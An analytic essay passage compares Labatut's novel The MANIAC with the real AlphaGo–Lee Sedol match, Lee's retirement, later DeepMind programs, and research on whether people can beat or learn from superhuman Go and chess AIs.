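Lee's later account of the move is hard to reconcile with a flash of inspiration. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* summarizes his memoir in English, calling it *Counting the Stones of Life*. According to this summary, Lee meant the move to make the computer miscalculate and would not have played it against a human. He felt that he had cheated, so in Game 5 he "played it straight" (the summary's wording) and lost. Librairie Coréenne's *Lee Sedol, Reading the Numbers of Life* (2025), a bookseller's page for the Korean edition with a note dated 22 August 2025, describes the book as his first public review of the match, so Labatut could not have known about it in 2023.

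Lee's earlier explanations were different. In the documentary, a DeepMind team member repeats Lee's statement that the wedge was the only move. Lee also said on the day of the game that he had found weaknesses in the software (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). In 2020 he told a television programme that he had won because "luck was on my side" (Kim, *Lee Sedol*).

These statements can all be true. The wedge may have been the only move that offered a chance, that chance may have depended on AlphaGo making an error, and Lee was lucky that it did. But the memoir appeared nine years after the game, when everyone knew how AlphaGo had failed, and hindsight may have made his intention seem clearer than it was. His remark about weaknesses is better evidence that he was already thinking about how AlphaGo in particular went wrong.

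Lee's feeling of having cheated is strange, because setting traps is normal in Go and one section of the memoir recommends confusing an opponent with ambiguous moves. Perhaps it bothered him that he had won by exploiting a flaw in a program rather than by beating another player's judgement. Labatut's Lee, who waits in a trance for something only he can hear, has no such qualms. The trance has a source in the documentary, where Fan Hui compares Lee to a wolf waiting in a winter forest, though he is describing Lee's patience rather than a trance.

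### In defence of the distortions

Labatut's changes don't affect the result of Game 4 or the order of its main events, but they make DeepMind's team seem more frantic than it was and Lee's move seem more miraculous. *The master of Go* documents most of these changes but defends Labatut. Its blogger compares him to W. G. Sebald and to Yasunari Kawabata, whose novel about a Go match grew out of his newspaper reports. The blogger also quotes Fernando Pessoa's *The Book of Disquiet*, where lying is "the soul's ideal language". On this view, people's feelings are too private for plain facts to convey, and invention lets others share them.

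The control-room scene gives this defence some support. One of the people in the documentary remembers trying "not to look horrified", and a novelist is entitled to write the scream that someone holds back in front of cameras. The defence works less well for Fan Hui's question or Garlock's "if it works", where the original words already expressed a feeling and Labatut replaced it with a simpler one. Kawabata is also an awkward precedent, because Labatut uses Hassabis's real name. Kawabata kept the old master's real name in his novel but gave the challenger, Kitani Minoru, an invented one, so that readers could tell they were meeting a character.

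## The ending: Lee's retirement and the claim of a turning point

The novel ends with four events: AlphaGo wins Game 5, the Korea Baduk Association gives it an honorary ninth-dan certificate, Lee retires, and a stronger program, AlphaZero, masters Go without studying human games. All four happened, but Labatut reverses the order of the last two. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017, and Lee retired in November 2019. The reversal makes Lee's retirement seem like the end of one era and AlphaZero like the start of the next, but professionals had known about self-taught programs for two years when Lee retired.

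### Game 5 and the certificate

The players would normally have drawn for colours in Game 5, but Lee asked for Black. Fan explains in *Renewal*, his commentary on the game, that AlphaGo preferred White and that Lee, who had just won with White, wanted to prove he could also win with Black.

At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee kill a group of its stones on the left. Hassabis told reporters afterwards that AlphaGo had seemed to make "quite a big mistake" early on and had then got back into an "incredibly close" game (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). Fan later studied the program's data and found that the exchange had barely changed its estimated chance of winning. The estimate was 56 percent at move 26, more than 70 percent by move 68 and 92 percent at move 144, so by that measure AlphaGo did not come back from behind. This is weak evidence on its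 own, because the same kind of estimate had been badly wrong two days earlier. But the dead stones were useful, because they limited Lee's replies elsewhere and helped AlphaGo make a large gain at the bottom of the board.

On Fan's account, Lee lost Game 5 partly because he reacted in a very human way to his windfall on the left. Feeling ahead, he played safe at move 79 instead of running into the centre. Fan guesses that Lee would have run in nine games out of ten, and calls the safe move perhaps the one Lee regretted most in the whole match. Lee resigned at move 280, and he told the press that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans".

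In the novel, Hassabis speaks of a twenty-year dream at the press conference. At the real one, he sounded more dazed than triumphant, saying, "We're just kind of stunned really."

The religious language at the novel's award ceremony was also used at the real one. Chicago Review of Books' *The Unruly Limits of Materialism in “The MANIAC”* quotes the novel's certificate, which honours AlphaGo for reaching a level "close to the territory of divinity". ITPro's *AlphaGo achieves near-divine status* gives almost the same wording for the real certificate. The association had announced the award before Game 5 began, and a spokeswoman said that no person or machine had received an honorary professional certificate before.

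NDTV reported that the association reserves ninth dan for players whose ability borders on "divinity". Lee was a ninth dan too, so the certificate put AlphaGo on his level, not above it. A reader who doesn't know Go could easily miss this and see people bowing down to a machine. The equal rank makes the novel's treatment of Lee more important. The documentary shows him at the award, but the novel has him leave before it, which presents AlphaGo as his successor.

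### Why Lee retired

Lee submitted his letter of retirement on 19 November 2019, after 24 years as a professional, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He explained his decision that month in an interview with the South Korean news agency Yonhap, quoted by CNN (2019). He said he had realised since the arrival of AI that he would not be at the top "even if I become the number one", however frantically he tried, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

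The ominous part of the line is therefore genuine, but Labatut made the first half grander. In the version that The New York Review of Books quotes, Lee says "even if I become the best that the world has ever known". The real Lee spoke of becoming "number one", a place in the rankings that he had held in the late 2000s and would have had to win back from younger players. His remark sounds like a tired 36-year-old professional asking whether the effort was still worth it. The novel turns it into a statement about the limits of any human being, including those not yet born.

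Lee had other reasons for retiring. Futurism reported from the same interview that he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and that as a South Korean he could not play in the Chinese or Japanese leagues. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2009* (2009) already describes him fighting the Korean association over its cut of international prize money and announcing an eighteen-month retirement. In 2013 he told an interviewer that he planned to retire within three years. According to Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires*, he also hinted at retirement in March 2019, after losing a special match to another human player, Ke Jie.

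The AI explanation can still be true, and Lee has stuck to it. He told a television programme in 2020 that AlphaGo "influenced my decision to retire", as Kim of The Asia Business Daily reported. But AlphaGo was one influence among others. Lee had often thought of leaving, and he kept playing for more than three and a half years after the match. The New York Review's "soon after" is wrong, though readers of the novel are likely to get the same impression.

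Lee's last match was also against a program, the South Korean HanDol, which had beaten the country's top five players. Lee predicted that he would lose the first game even with a two-stone head start. He won it, lost the second game without a head start, and then lost the decider in his home county of Sinan. American Go E-Journal quotes him saying afterwards that some of the younger players would have beaten HanDol. He presumably meant with the same head start, but the remark is still odd, because he had just retired on the grounds that machines were unbeatable.

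### Two programs with similar names

Trapani, summarising the novel's warning, mistakenly writes that AlphaZero defeated AlphaGo by 100 games to none. *Former Go champion beaten by DeepMind retires after declaring AI invincible* (2019) reports that a different program, AlphaGo Zero, won all 100 games after three days of playing against itself. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) explains that DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero first and then generalised it into AlphaZero, which could learn other two-player games.

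| Program | Learned from | Games | Result in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (March 2016) | Human games, then self-play | Go | Beat Lee 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Self-play only | Go | Beat the AlphaGo that had played Lee, 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | Self-play only | Go, chess, shogi | Beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero, 60–40 |

The confusion may be Trapani's rather than Labatut's. It hardly weakens the argument, because both programs learned without human games. If Labatut did merge them, though, he credited a single program with both the most lopsided score and the widest range of games.

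Two findings that David Silver and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2017 bear on how inhuman AlphaGo Zero was. Starting from random moves, the program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them for other variations. It was also surprisingly slow to learn the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn in their first lessons. It therefore reached much of the same knowledge as people by a different route.

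### What Labatut claims for the match

The novel's narrator calls what is coming "a future that inspires hope and horror". Nautilus' *The Creeping Techno-Horror of “The MANIAC”* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which some people want to welcome this future and many others want to keep the "mad dream" out of reach. The Nautilus reviewer thinks the point is the pairing with the atomic bomb in the middle part, and admits that a computer winning a board game is "almost anecdotal" beside it. The pairing creates an atmosphere of unease around AlphaGo but gives no evidence that AlphaGo was dangerous.

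Labatut was more explicit in the October 2023 NPR interview. He said the match's two famous moves "show us something about the world that we're very quickly moving into", and a moment later that "we're suddenly faced with a mist that nobody can see beyond". These remarks are hard to reconcile, since we cannot learn much from an event about a future that nobody can see. Perhaps he meant that the match shows what it will feel like to live among things we don't understand.

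Labatut's essay *The Gods of Logic*, published in Harper's Magazine in 2024, is calmer. It mentions AlphaGo in a single clause ("AlphaGo pummeled the world champion of Go, Lee Sedol"), in a list with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and the image generator DALL-E 2. Labatut is more worried about AI's effects on society, culture and economics than about superintelligence, which he calls "less likely and perhaps even impossible". He also writes that the limits we place on AI "remain decisions to be made", and he wants to stop it from giving more power to the few who can build it. A reader who knew only the novel's ending, in which one program replaces another and Lee retires, might not guess that Labatut considered so much undecided.

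Critics disagree about whether the final part succeeds as writing. Becca Rothfeld, in *The Washington Post*, called it the book's "most extraordinary" segment. *The New York Review of Books* found that at times it could have come from ChatGPT. Garrett Biggs, in the *Chicago Review of Books*, thought it fell flat because Lee and Hassabis lack von Neumann's mystique, and that the line about hope and horror made the novel sound like "a stale thinkpiece". Biggs is right about that line, but the play-by-play is better than the two unfavourable reviews suggest, because readers who don't play Go need plain description to follow a game.

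Labatut's reading contains three claims: that machines now play Go better than people, that people cannot understand how they do it, and that the match foreshadows what will happen outside Go. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Can people still beat the machines?

Go programs are now indisputably stronger than humans in ordinary play. Lee hoped in March 2016 that humans "still have a good chance", but about a year later AlphaGo beat the world's best player, Ke Jie, 3–0. Programs have improved a great deal since.

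The claim that AI "cannot be defeated" at Go is false for at least one superhuman program, KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat it. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it in ordinary play. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo failed to defend the ring in time, though a competent human would have noticed the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo bot without help from a computer.

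In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this attack: training KataGo on examples of the trap, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. New attackers still beat the three versions in 91, 81 and 78 percent of games, respectively. Nobody can test the attack on the AlphaGo of 2016, which DeepMind has retired, but the original attack also worked on other programs built on similar principles.

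Lee was wrong that AI cannot be defeated, though no one could have known this in 2019. A person can beat a superhuman program by finding a gap in its knowledge, which is roughly what Lee did in Game 4, but not by playing better Go.

### Can people understand how they play?

In Game 5, AlphaGo's move 40 was a jump that loosely connected its groups on both sides of the board. Fan writes that it "surpassed our imagination" but that everyone agreed it was right once they had seen it, and he explains why in a paragraph. The professionals could not have found the move, but they understood it within minutes. Labatut's account of the match tends to treat being unable to find a move as the same thing as being unable to understand it.

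Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for the same effect on a large scale. They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021, and used KataGo to compare each one with the move the program would have chosen. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more previously untried moves, and these new moves were more often good.

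This shows that people learned from the machines, but it is weaker evidence that they understood them. Because KataGo evaluated the play, a player who had memorised the openings it rates highly would score well without knowing the reasons for them. Lee makes a similar complaint in The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, where he compares learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet.

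Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) used chess to run a better test of understanding in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about a position, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human play. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. All four did better the second time, and because they had not seen the new positions before, they could not have been repeating memorised answers.

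The study tested only four players, and without a comparison group, some of their gain could have come from practice. Hassabis is one of the researchers, and DeepMind has an interest in the result. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people cannot learn what these programs have learned. The study used only ideas selected as teachable, so it doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero learned cannot be taught, and Labatut's claim could still be true of that part.

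If anything about these programs is alien, it is probably the way they lose. A strong player can learn to appreciate a fifth-line shoulder hit, but it is much harder to understand how a program that plays better than any human can fail to detect that its own stones are surrounded.

### From the board to the world

*Prisoners of Logic*, a review in Dispatches, doubts that the match tells us anything about life outside Go, and draws support from the novel itself. Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who founded game theory with von Neumann and one of the narrators of the novel's middle part, says that von Neumann proved there is a rational course of action, but "only for two players with diametrically opposing goals", and that "life is so much more than a game". He is referring to a theorem from 1928, which shows that in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the most a player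 can guarantee equals the least the opponent can hold that player to, provided that both may choose their moves partly at random.

Go is an even tidier case. Neither player has hidden information, and every position has a best result that perfect play would reach, so AlphaGo always had a right answer to aim at and a clear win or loss to learn from, whereas a war or a labour market provides neither. This is a strong objection to any argument that draws conclusions about society directly from the match.

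Hassabis would reply that the methods have worked outside Go. He credits AlphaGo with showing that DeepMind's techniques were ready for science, and points to AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. Over three million researchers use it. Of the systems he names, AlphaGo's closest descendant is AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements. Both are real successes, but in areas where a program's answers can be checked. Chemists have measured many protein structures, and software can verify a formal proof. These systems extend AlphaGo's success to problems that resemble Go in this respect, so most of the Dispatches objection still stands.

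In 2023 Biggs made a different criticism, writing that AlphaGo might be the first glimmer of true artificial intelligence or "nothing more than a souped-up cousin" of Deep Blue. The comparison has some merit, since both programs searched through future moves and each could play only one game. But later results have weakened his doubt about where AI was heading. According to Hassabis, a version of DeepMind's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 with an approach inspired by AlphaGo. He also reports that AlphaEvolve, the company's coding agent, found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation on which nearly all modern neural networks depend. Labatut was therefore right to expect AI to go far beyond board games. AlphaGo deserves only part of the credit, because these systems also depend on language models, which came from a largely separate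 line of research.

Hassabis now describes the match much as the novel does. In The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026), he calls move 37 the "most incredible moment" and says the match signalled the advances of the next decade. But in his anniversary essay he is more modest about the move than Labatut is. He calls it a glimpse of what AI could do, and writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just finding a new strategy in it.

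### What Lee has said since

Lee sounds more like Labatut's character in his later remarks than in anything he said in 2016. In July 2024, nine months after the novel came out, he told *The New York Times* that losing to AI "meant my entire world was collapsing", according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI defeat*. He said that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but that much of that awe had disappeared since AI arrived. He was also giving talks to prepare others, and warned students and parents at an education fair in Seoul that "it may not be a happy ending". Kim adds that Lee had retired because he could no longer enjoy playing.

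Nothing Lee said that week supports Labatut's claim that the match terrified him. But if Lee's memory is accurate, he was hiding a good deal of distress at the press conferences, and Labatut guessed how Lee felt better than the reporters did. Eight years of watching AI improve may also have made the defeat seem worse in retrospect.

Lee is more cheerful at company events. In March 2024 he told Google Korea that the world needs AI and that controlling its speed is key. For DeepMind's anniversary page two years later, he called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future". On 9 March 2026 he appeared at the Four Seasons in Seoul, where he had played the match, to help the software company Enhans launch its AI agents, according to a press release on Ground News' *Lee Sedol marks AlphaGo anniversary with AI collaboration* (2026). In April, Hassabis presented him with a plaque at a Google event in Seoul.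 By then Lee was teaching at a science and technology university in Ulsan.

These statements are compatible with the darker ones, since someone can find AI both useful and painful. But Google or another AI company provided the platform for each of these statements, so the *New York Times* interview is probably a better guide to how Lee feels about the defeat.
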